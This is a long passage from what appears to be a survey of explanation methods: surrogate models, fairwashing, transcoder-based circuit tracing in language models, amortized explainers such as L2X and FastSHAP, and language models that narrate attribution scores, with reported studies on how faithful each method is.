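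In the same paper, 46 graduate students answered questions about a tree and a rule list fitted to a model of diabetes risk. For one question, they had to work out which conditions applied to a particular group of patients. With the tree, 91% answered correctly, compared with 65% with the rule list, although the tree was much larger. Each rule in a rule list applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so readers have to keep track of the earlier rules too.

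### Copying a language model's decisions

A language model can take almost any text and produce almost any text, so nobody can copy all of it into a tree. Researchers instead pick one decision the model makes repeatedly and fit a surrogate to that. The surrogates described here use only the model's outputs, though others use its activations.

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, fitted rules to two language models that label prompts as harmful or harmless, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. For each prompt, another language model proposes reasons for and against the label. LIME identifies the words that influenced the decision, and a checking step discards reasons that those words don't support. In one example, a filter wrongly labelled a cook's question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The explanation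 listed the severed heads and distressing imagery as reasons for the label, and the culinary context as a reason against it. The method then merges similar reasons into broader ones, checks that each broader reason follows from those it replaces, and turns the merged reasons into a list of rules.

Across seven datasets, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of prompts and with LlamaGuard on 57% to 97%. The highest figures came from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which are collections of harmful requests, so a surrogate that labeled every prompt harmful would also do well on them. On XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look dangerous, agreement was 74% for Granite Guardian and 60% for LlamaGuard.

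An older method that builds a decision tree from individual words agreed with LlamaGuard more often than the new rules did on five of the seven datasets. But on XSTest its F1 score was 0.08, despite 63% agreement. A tree would produce that pattern if it labelled nearly every prompt harmless, much like the surrogate that declines every loan. Neither method helped people predict LlamaGuard's labels much better than guessing. Eighteen IBM staff each saw one of the two kinds of explanation and predicted the labels for ten XSTest prompts. They were right 60% of the time with the new rules and 58% with the older method.

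Surrogates can take forms other than trees and rules. *Learning to Explain* (2025) builds a surrogate of a language model's classifications from prototypes, which are typical sentences that the reader can compare with the text being classified. A short program can describe behaviour that develops over time. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues had four language models from 2025 play rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple bots, for 90,000 moves per model. They then ran an automated search for Python programs that predicted each model's next move from the game so far, with a penalty for complicated code.

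Wang and colleagues scored each program by the probability it gave to moves in games that it had not been fitted to. On this measure, the programs predicted GPT OSS 120B about as well as a neural network trained for the same task, and predicted Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 better than the network did. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps a table of how often each of the opponent's moves follows each other move, while the one for GPT OSS 120B only counts the opponent's moves. This fits the results of the games, since Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the bots more often than GPT OSS 120B did, but it does not establish that either model keeps such a table. Many programs predicted the moves almost equally well, so Wang and colleagues studied the simplest one whose score was within 0.005 of the best. They treat these programs as hypotheses about the models, not as their true mechanisms.

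### Choosing a flattering copy

An opaque model normally has many good surrogates. Vidal and Ferry describe the same pattern in ordinary prediction, called the Rashomon effect, where models with nearly identical accuracy often rely on different features. It appears even when one method copies the same model repeatedly. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from their diabetes model, using 2,000 samples for each, and pairs of trees shared 52% of their nodes on average. With 20,000 samples, they shared 67%.

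A company with an unfair model can publish whichever surrogate makes the model look best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named the practice in *Fairwashing*. Their program produces many short rule lists and scores each on its disagreement with the model, its length and its unfairness. The company then picks one.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still understate the gap between groups in a model's decisions. Suppose a model approves 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that approves 50 more women but otherwise copies the model's decisions has a fidelity of 95% and a gap of only 10 points. If it approves 100 more women, the gap disappears and fidelity is still 90%.

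The same group tested this on real data in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021). They fitted surrogates that were less than half as unfair as their targets, by four measures. Fidelity stayed above 92% on a dataset about income, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit-card default and 81% on re-arrest. This was only slightly lower than the fidelity of surrogates fitted without a fairness constraint. The fairer surrogates also kept similar fidelity on people they had not been fitted to, and on other models trained for the same task, so an auditor could not expose them by testing them on new cases.

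Aïvodji and colleagues suggest computing the full range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, a company could choose a flattering surrogate. An auditor who can query the target can check for such gaps more simply by comparing the target's own approval rates for men and women, without using a surrogate.

### Should a readable model replace the original?

Rudin argues that these problems make surrogates unfit for high-stakes decisions. A surrogate that agrees with its target 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. Reporting fidelity for each leaf narrows down where the errors are but doesn't remove them.

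A real case resembles Rudin's example of a surrogate that relies on race when its target does not. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race itself. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

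COMPAS also illustrates Rudin's case for readable models. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant, while the three-rule list mentioned earlier is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. With that many entries, if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of the completed forms will contain an error.

For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests prohibiting the use of a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the stronger proposal would put the burden of proof on the deployer, and black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions.

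One reply is that readable models lose accuracy on some data. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that many real problems are beyond them, and cites an argument that doctors should use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average. In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease results, an ordinary decision tree was less accurate than the network, at 71.0% against 84.5%. But the tree that TREPAN extracted from the network was right 81.8% of the time. A hospital could have used that tree in place of the network, with about eight more errors among the 303 patients.

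When the data are tables of meaningful features, a small surrogate with high fidelity is often a sign that a readable model would be enough. Rudin found the same in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The reply is much stronger for text. No known short list of rules can detect harmful prompts as well as a language model can, and the IBM rules often failed to match the filters they copied. Images fall in between. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought large gains there, but argues that developers can build some readability into them without losing accuracy.

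*No silver bullet* objects that readable models need explaining too, because the reasons read from them can include irrelevant conditions. In the two-split loan tree, the path for applicant 5 is "stable income, not low debt, declined". The income condition is irrelevant because the tree declines everyone without low debt. This is a fair point against treating a tree as its own explanation, but it doesn't favour surrogates, which are often trees too. A program can also find and remove the redundant conditions quickly.

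Rudin's proposals are for people who choose the model, but many people who need an explanation don't have that choice. A journalist or outside auditor has to study the model in use, and may only be able to query it. Telling them to use a readable model doesn't help, although a law requiring the deployer to use one would.

Surrogates are best used for finding faults. An auditor can check anything suspicious in a surrogate against the target, so a 10% error rate leads to some wasted checks rather than a wrong verdict about a person. Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree classified some patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had an unrelated diagnosis, such as a fungal nail infection. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was present in both the target and the data. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and might have received advice that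 lowered their risk. The model could therefore have led a hospital to withdraw preventive care from patients who were benefiting from it. A ranking of features across all patients didn't reveal the pattern, because it held only in that subgroup.

Surrogates are much less reliable for showing that a fault is absent. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani and colleagues trained ten random forests to predict students' grades on a 20-point scale and extracted a tree from each. Gender appeared in seven of the trees, and changing a student's recorded gender moved the corresponding forests' predictions by 0.31 to 0.70 points on average. The other three trees did not include gender, but changing it still moved their forests' predictions by 0.11 to 0.32 points.

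## Surrogates for the internal computation of a language model

A surrogate tree can match all of a model's decisions while using different features or combining the same features differently. Researchers can rule out more of these mismatches by making the surrogate match the model's intermediate results as well as its outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to checking a sorting algorithm. Many algorithms can sort a list, but two that hold the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm.

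A language model's layers are natural places to make the comparison. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. An MLP has thousands of simple units called neurons. Anyone with access to the model can record each neuron's value, but a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, so the values explain little.

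### Imitating each layer with features

A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP. It takes the same input and predicts the MLP's output, using a much larger set of units of which only a few are active at once. Researchers call these units features, although they sit inside the surrogate and are not features of the input like income or debt. For an MLP with input x and output y, the transcoder computes

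a = JumpReLU(W₁ · x)

ŷ = W₂ · a

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and a lists how active each feature is. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (penalty for active features)

The first term measures the error and the second keeps most features at zero, so λ sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity, much as the penalties in LIME and tree extraction do. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested the method on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

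*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) applied a variant of the transcoder, the cross-layer transcoder, to Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a small research model with 18 layers. Each feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one, so a single feature can replace a chain of near-duplicates across layers. The largest versions had 30 million features for Haiku and 10 million for the small model.

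Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. These names are approximate. Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" from text examples alone. When they plotted its activation on every two-digit addition problem, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

### How closely the replacement matches

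The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs and keeps the original attention. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 235 active. These errors compound from layer to layer. The 18-layer replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

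As with other surrogates, how closely the surrogate matches the model depends on the inputs. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the AI company Goodfire, reports 59% token accuracy for a cross-layer transcoder that the company trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from the memory tasks it studied.

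To study one prompt, researchers subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP's output at each layer and token, then add the difference back as a constant error term. They also fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

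An exact match on that prompt is therefore no evidence that the surrogate is good. In the loan example, the equal-weight surrogate scored applicant 8 at 0.675 instead of 0.8, and an error term of 0.125 would correct this. Adding the same term for applicant 6 gives a score of 0.55, so the surrogate would approve an applicant whom the model scores at 0.3 and declines.

### Tracing which features fed which

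From the local replacement model, a program draws an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the weight of all the direct paths between them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the connections into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the program removes nodes with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group related features by hand.

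Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs and no readable meaning. The replacement score measures their importance as the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to input tokens rather than error terms. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence began in error terms. Using a separate transcoder for each layer lowered the score to 0.37. In a much worse case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

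### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" feed features that promote the names of capitals. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph therefore contains a Texas step before the answer, although Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also uses shortcut reasoning.

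The graph describes the surrogate, so the researchers tested it by changing the original model. They calculated what a group of features contributes to the MLP outputs, altered that contribution inside Haiku, and let the later layers run. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features that promote capitals largely unaffected, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the features that promote capitals, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

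They then looked for California features by running the same analysis on a prompt that named Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They also tried places that are not US states, and some of those swaps needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

### What the swap tests

The swap tests the graph because Haiku, not the surrogate, produced "Sacramento". If the Texas and California features were unrelated to Haiku's computation, swapping them would be unlikely to produce the one city the graph predicts. The result is good evidence that Haiku's later layers use information about the state to choose the capital on this prompt.

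The swap is weaker evidence about how Haiku normally represents that information. Šekrst and Geld argue that measuring the effect in the original model reduces the dependence on the surrogate but doesn't remove it, because the features still belong to the transcoder. Adding enough information about California could change the answer even if Haiku has no single component for Texas. The swap also doesn't measure how much the usual answer depends on the Texas step and how much on the shortcut.

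Some of the other results were almost certain in advance. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct effects of one feature on another are "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. The fall in the Texas features after suppressing Dallas may therefore add little evidence. Effects several steps later, especially on the answer, are more informative. The interventions were also strong, as researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero changed too little. They typically reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

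The graphs predict the direction of an effect better than its details. In the addition problem 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on the 18-layer model, making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then comparing how its effects spread. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

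The graph also cannot show why information moved from one token to another, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt.

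### Simplified models on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified model can match the original on familiar data but diverge from it on new data. They trained small two-layer language models to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. To pick the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Its attention finds it by comparing a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position.

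Friedman and colleagues simplified this step by keeping only the main directions in which the lists vary, by replacing each list with the centre of its nearest cluster, or by putting all the attention on the highest-scoring position. With just four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so a researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

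Single-position attention matched the original model on new patterns. On deeper nesting it erred in the opposite direction, scoring slightly above the original's accuracy of about 75%.

The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java, simplified one attention head at a time (one of several attention units that run in parallel within a layer), and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the new languages. The researchers found no clear gap on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code.

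These models were tiny, and the simplifications were cruder than a transcoder. But a transcoder is also trained on a particular set of text, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that even one with no error on that text could behave differently on other text.

### The same output by a different mechanism

Olah built an example in which a transcoder gives the right output in the wrong way. The target is a network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. For each number it computes

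|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned these same units. Olah then made one list, with three 1s followed by zeros, 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that recognised the whole list, although the target does not treat that list specially. The sparsity penalty encourages this, because the extra feature can do the work of three.

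Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In this example, training the transcoder to match both the target's output and its Jacobian removed the memorised feature.

A cross-layer transcoder can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small network that evaluates a logical formula in a known series of steps. The transcoder can replace the series with several one-step computations that give the same result, because an early feature can write directly to later layers. This avoids the training penalty for activating intermediate features. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case in a prompt about Copenhagen. Separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, but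 the cross-layer version did not show this interaction.

This bias would tend to hide intermediate steps rather than invent them, so it is not a strong objection to the Texas step in the Dallas graph. It is a better reason to doubt the shortcut, because the direct path from Dallas to Austin could be a longer computation that the transcoder has compressed.

Researchers can also run the method on a behaviour they already partly understand. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier work found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire found transcoder features that favour later years, but these features did not neatly reproduce that mechanism. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it could promote 62 even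 when the starting year was 1790. Goodfire suggests that measuring the feature alone may miss how it combines with others.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 13 public transcoders for language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many of the transcoders' features were near-copies of single neurons in the original model. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these near-copies accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations.

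The near-copies also provided most of the match with the original's mechanism. In one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The near-copies alone also scored about 0.3, and all the other features together scored only about 0.05. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with a million features twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared in both runs. Features that change when training is repeated are unlikely to be parts of the original model.

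Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement from the model's original neurons, keeping only the most active ones at each token and adding a small trained correction. It matched the original model's next-token probabilities better than the transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, and so did Shabalin and Piotrowski when they left out the correction. They trained the correction partly to match the next-token probabilities, which gives the neurons an advantage on that measure. Still, the result shows that a transcoder can reduce its reconstruction error by capturing details that hardly affect what the model writes.

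These findings apply less directly to the Dallas graph, because Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly studied transcoders that cover one layer each. A Jacobian also describes only small changes, but the Texas swap was a large one. Transcoders do pick up some concepts that single neurons miss. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best-matching neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases as units or whether the transcoder created them.

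## Explainers trained to mark features or write reasons

LIME and Kernel SHAP start afresh with every input, and one explanation can take thousands of queries to the target model. A lender that has to explain every decision could instead train a second network to produce the explanations. Training takes a lot of computation, but each explanation then takes a single pass through the second network. Researchers call this amortized explanation because the computation used for training is spread over all the later explanations.

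Some of these explainers mark features and others write sentences. Developers train the first kind on the target model's outputs, but have often trained the second kind on sentences that people wrote.

### Choosing the features that predict the output

In 2018, Chen, Song and colleagues introduced L2X in *Learning to Explain*, which shares its short title with the 2025 paper on prototypes. L2X has two networks. A selector reads the whole input and picks k features. A predictor receives only those features, with zeros in place of the rest, and guesses the target's output. The developer trains both together to make this quantity as large as possible:

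average of log q(y | x_S)

Here S is the set of features picked for input x, x_S is their values, y is the target's output, and q is the probability the predictor assigns to y. Raising this average raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the chosen features and the output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

A feature is either selected or not, so a small change in the selector's weights usually leaves the selection unchanged and provides no useful gradient for training. L2X therefore allows features to be partly selected during training. After training, it keeps the k features with the highest scores.

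Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a classifier of film reviews that was right 90% of the time. The reviews averaged 231 words, and L2X picked ten from each. When the researchers blanked out the other words and ran the classifier again, it gave the same label for over 90% of reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, about as often as people who read the whole review. But the user sets the number of words in advance, so L2X would still pick ten for a decision that depended on one.

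### Learning to output Shapley values

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to output a Shapley value for every feature. Computing correct Shapley values to use as training examples would cost too much, so FastSHAP uses Kernel SHAP's regression as its training loss. At each step, the program draws an input x and a random group of features S, and adjusts the network to reduce

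[ f(S) − f(none) − Σ φᵢ(x) ]²

The sum runs over the features in S, φᵢ(x) is the network's number for feature i, and f(S) is the target's output when only the features in S are known. The program draws each group S with probability proportional to its Kernel SHAP weight. If the numbers must add up to the right total, the true Shapley values minimise the average error for every input. A flexible enough network with enough data would therefore learn to output them.

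FastSHAP can correct its total by dividing any shortfall equally among the features. Suppose its values for applicant 8 are 0.20 for income, 0.26 for debt and 0.18 for credit history. They add up to 0.64, but the total should be 0.70, so the correction adds 0.02 to each, giving 0.22, 0.28 and 0.20. The true values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The sum of squared errors falls from 0.0030 to 0.0018, although the value for debt gets worse. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction always brings the values as a whole closer to the true ones.

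On four tabular datasets, the original Kernel SHAP needed at least 600 queries per input to match the accuracy of one FastSHAP pass, and the best alternative needed at least 200. The saving was much larger on images. Explaining 1,000 small photographs took Kernel SHAP 454 minutes and FastSHAP about two seconds, after 694 minutes of training. Including training, FastSHAP therefore takes less total time when there are more than about 1,500 photographs to explain. On a second set of images, where training took 146 minutes, the threshold is about 135.

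Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for images of this size, so the researchers removed the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly accuracy fell. FastSHAP did best on this test. When they kept only the top regions, a slow version of Kernel SHAP that handled missing regions the same way FastSHAP does did better, scoring 0.86 to FastSHAP's 0.78 on the small photographs. Kernel SHAP users can also reduce the error on an important case by running more queries, while FastSHAP users have to accept the network's error, which may be larger for an applicant unlike those in the training data.

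### Passing the answer through the choice of features

L2X's selector receives the whole input and is trained together with the predictor, so the two networks can learn a code in which the choice of feature encodes the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to pick a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor then classified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness is not enough to distinguish ten digits, but the selector can recognise the digit first and signal it by picking a different pixel for each.

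A selector for the loan model could do the same by marking credit history for every approved applicant and income for every declined one. A predictor trained with it would predict all eight outcomes correctly. But credit history alone doesn't help a reader predict the outcome, because the model approves one in four applicants whether or not they have a long history.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on randomly chosen features. Because the choice is random, EVAL-X can learn only from the features' values. When they gave EVAL-X the pixels that L2X had picked, its accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Training a new predictor on L2X's own selections would not have exposed the problem, because that predictor could learn the code too.

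The single pixel was an extreme setting. The researchers chose the fewest features that kept accuracy within 5% of a model that saw the whole image, and they were explaining the true labels rather than a target model's outputs. In Chen and colleagues' digit test, L2X picked four of 49 patches, and the original classifier, which had not learned any code, saw only those four. It gave the same answer as for the full image 95.8% of the time. This result is better evidence that the patches were informative, although a classifier may behave oddly on images that are mostly blank.

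Jethani and colleagues also proposed a fix, REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random selections and then trains the selector against that predictor. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods by the regions they marked on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X had 3.57, where 1 is best. The radiologists judged whether the marked regions were enough for a diagnosis, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

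A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin shows whether the heart is injured. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan may best predict the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be the better predictor. A selector can use the troponin result to choose between the two images but mark only the chosen image, so the reader doesn't learn why that image mattered.

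*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives one definition that covers both faults. An explanation encodes the answer if knowing which features it chose helps predict the output even when the values of those features are already known. In the loan example, the probability of approval is 0.25 given a long credit history, but 1 if we also know that the selector marked it.

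By this definition, EVAL-X is only a partial check. An explanation that gets the best possible EVAL-X score cannot be encoding the answer, but short explanations rarely get that score. In one simulation, EVAL-X scored a misleading explanation, which hid the controlling feature, higher (−0.4) than one that always showed the same feature and so hid nothing (−0.6). Puli and colleagues' score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for any information carried by the choice of features itself. It ranked the two correctly, and it also showed that REAL-X still hides controlling features. On a set of cat and dog images, where the colour of one patch determined which animal counted, REAL-X marked the right animal but never the colour.

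Puli and colleagues found the same fault when Llama 3, a language model from Meta, explained its own answers. They wrote short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and ended with a sentence that sometimes told the reader to swap the two. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and all the words it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

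### Sentences learned from people

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to explain a classifier of 200 North American bird species. The network receives the classifier's internal features for a photograph, along with the predicted species, and writes a sentence that might, for example, mention a western grebe's red eye. The researchers distinguished introspection, which describes how a model reached its output, from justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits that output, and aimed only for justification.

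During training, the network tries to increase

log p(human sentence | image, species) + λ · p(species | written sentence)

The first term rewards sentences like those people had written to describe the birds in the photographs, not to explain classifications. The second term comes from another classifier, which predicts the species from the sentence alone, so it rewards mentioning distinguishing features. Neither term depends on what the bird classifier used to identify the species. If the bird classifier had recognised the grebe from the water around it, a sentence about the grebe's red eye would earn the same reward.

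The network learned to mention distinguishing features. The sentence classifier identified the species from 59% of the network's sentences, compared with 22% of human ones. Two experienced bird watchers ranked its explanations against four alternatives for 91 photographs and gave them the best average rank, but the margin was small. The network's explanations averaged 2.78, the next best averaged 2.92, and random ranking would average 3.

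Hendricks and colleagues also gave the network false labels. When they labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a brightly coloured bird, the network's sentence mentioned colours that were not in the photograph. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) adds a critic, a second network that checks whether the features mentioned are visible. The critic can catch an invented red belly, but it can't tell when a sentence cites a real red eye that the classifier ignored.

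Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, built a system that gives reasons for the moves of a program that plays Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, producing 225 comments matched to moves. The researchers turned these comments into a grammar that could generate many similar sentences, then trained a translation network to turn the state of the game and the move into a sentence. On three maps, the network produced the right kind of comment 69% to 80% of the time, compared with at most 20% for always giving the most common kind.

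In a second test, 53 people watched three robots that moved identically. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. Participants most often ranked the robot that gave rationalizations first for satisfaction. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationalization need not reflect how the agent decided. They recommend the method because it is quick and builds rapport with non-experts.

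*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger study, which collected over 2,000 comments from 60 players and used them to train two models to write explanations. One model was given only the squares near the frog, and the other was given the whole board. For the same move to the left, the first wrote that the frog was getting ready to jump to the next log, and the second wrote that the logs above would not arrive in time. Only the model had changed, so the player's reasons cannot explain the difference. When 65 people compared the two styles, 48 had more confidence in an agent that gave the fuller explanations and 15 in one that gave the shorter ones. The moves in these studies came from human players, so the explanations did not describe any program's decisions.

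An explainer of this kind learns to predict what a person would say about a given move in a given situation. If a program that plans ten moves ahead and one that moves at random make the same move in the same position, the explainer receives the same input and produces the same sentence. Better human comments would make its explanations more convincing but not more faithful, because training never compares the explanations with the program's computation. The bird network does receive internal features of its target, so its sentences could vary with the target's computation, but its training does not reward it for reporting that computation.

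### Language models that describe attribution scores

Many newer systems separate finding the reasons from writing them down. A program computes LIME or SHAP scores and puts them into a prompt, and a language model turns them into prose. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, restricts the language model to this task so that it does not invent its own reasons for the decision. The prose is then based on scores that depend on the model being explained, and anyone can check it against them.

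Developers do not always make that check. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, use this design for power-system faults and building energy use, and report nearly perfect fidelity and stability. Both measures apply to the SHAP and LIME scores, so they would stay the same even if the language model misreported every score.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) includes a worked example in which a language model misreported the scores it was putting into words. According to the scores, age, income and the purpose of the loan all lowered the estimated risk, but the language model wrote that all three raised it. Of its four statements that could be checked, only the one about renting was right. It also wrote that the loan's purpose set the case apart, when according to the scores it was the loan's size, which the language model did not mention.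 This single example does not show how often such errors occur.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026) measured such errors across several datasets and language models. It checked whether the prose correctly stated each feature's value and direction of influence, and whether it ranked the top features correctly. In 86% of the direction errors, the prose cited a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. Most ranking errors were milder, since in 82% of them the prose named the correct top three features in the wrong order.

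Some errors occurred because the language model relied on what a feature value seems to mean instead of on its score. On a German credit dataset, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, although it sounds like a disadvantage. That value and two similar ones accounted for 43% of the errors of direction on that dataset. In other cases, the language model misstated a feature's effect to match the outcome. For a third of the cases in a dataset on student performance, all three top features favoured a pass, and two Mistral models wrongly described favourable features as risks. The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, made the fewest errors overall, so better models may reduce the problem. The errors also affect some groups of people more than others, because the feature values that trigger them are more common in those groups.

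Omissions seem less serious in at least one medical system. *NEURON* (2026) reports that its narratives covered 94% of the total weight in the SHAP scores. They scored 0.793 for how well they helped a reader make sense of the result, compared with 0.270 for the raw scores. But coverage does not measure whether a narrative gets the direction of a feature's effect right. The loan narrative covered four features and reversed three of them, and readers are more likely to believe such a mistake when the narrative is easy to understand.

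Developers can catch many of these errors automatically. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the rank, direction and value of each feature from the finished prose. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for correction. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) requires every number in the prose to come from the scores. The baseline, contributions and any remainder must also add up to the stated estimate. An explanation of applicant 8 would pass this arithmetic check with 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.8.

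These checks can show that the prose matches the scores, but the scores may have the faults of any LIME or SHAP explanation. The checks also miss reasons that the prose adds to those in the table. The claim that applicant 8's stable income "shows reliability" could have the right value, direction and rank, even though nothing in the loan model represents reliability.

### Changing the reasons but not the output

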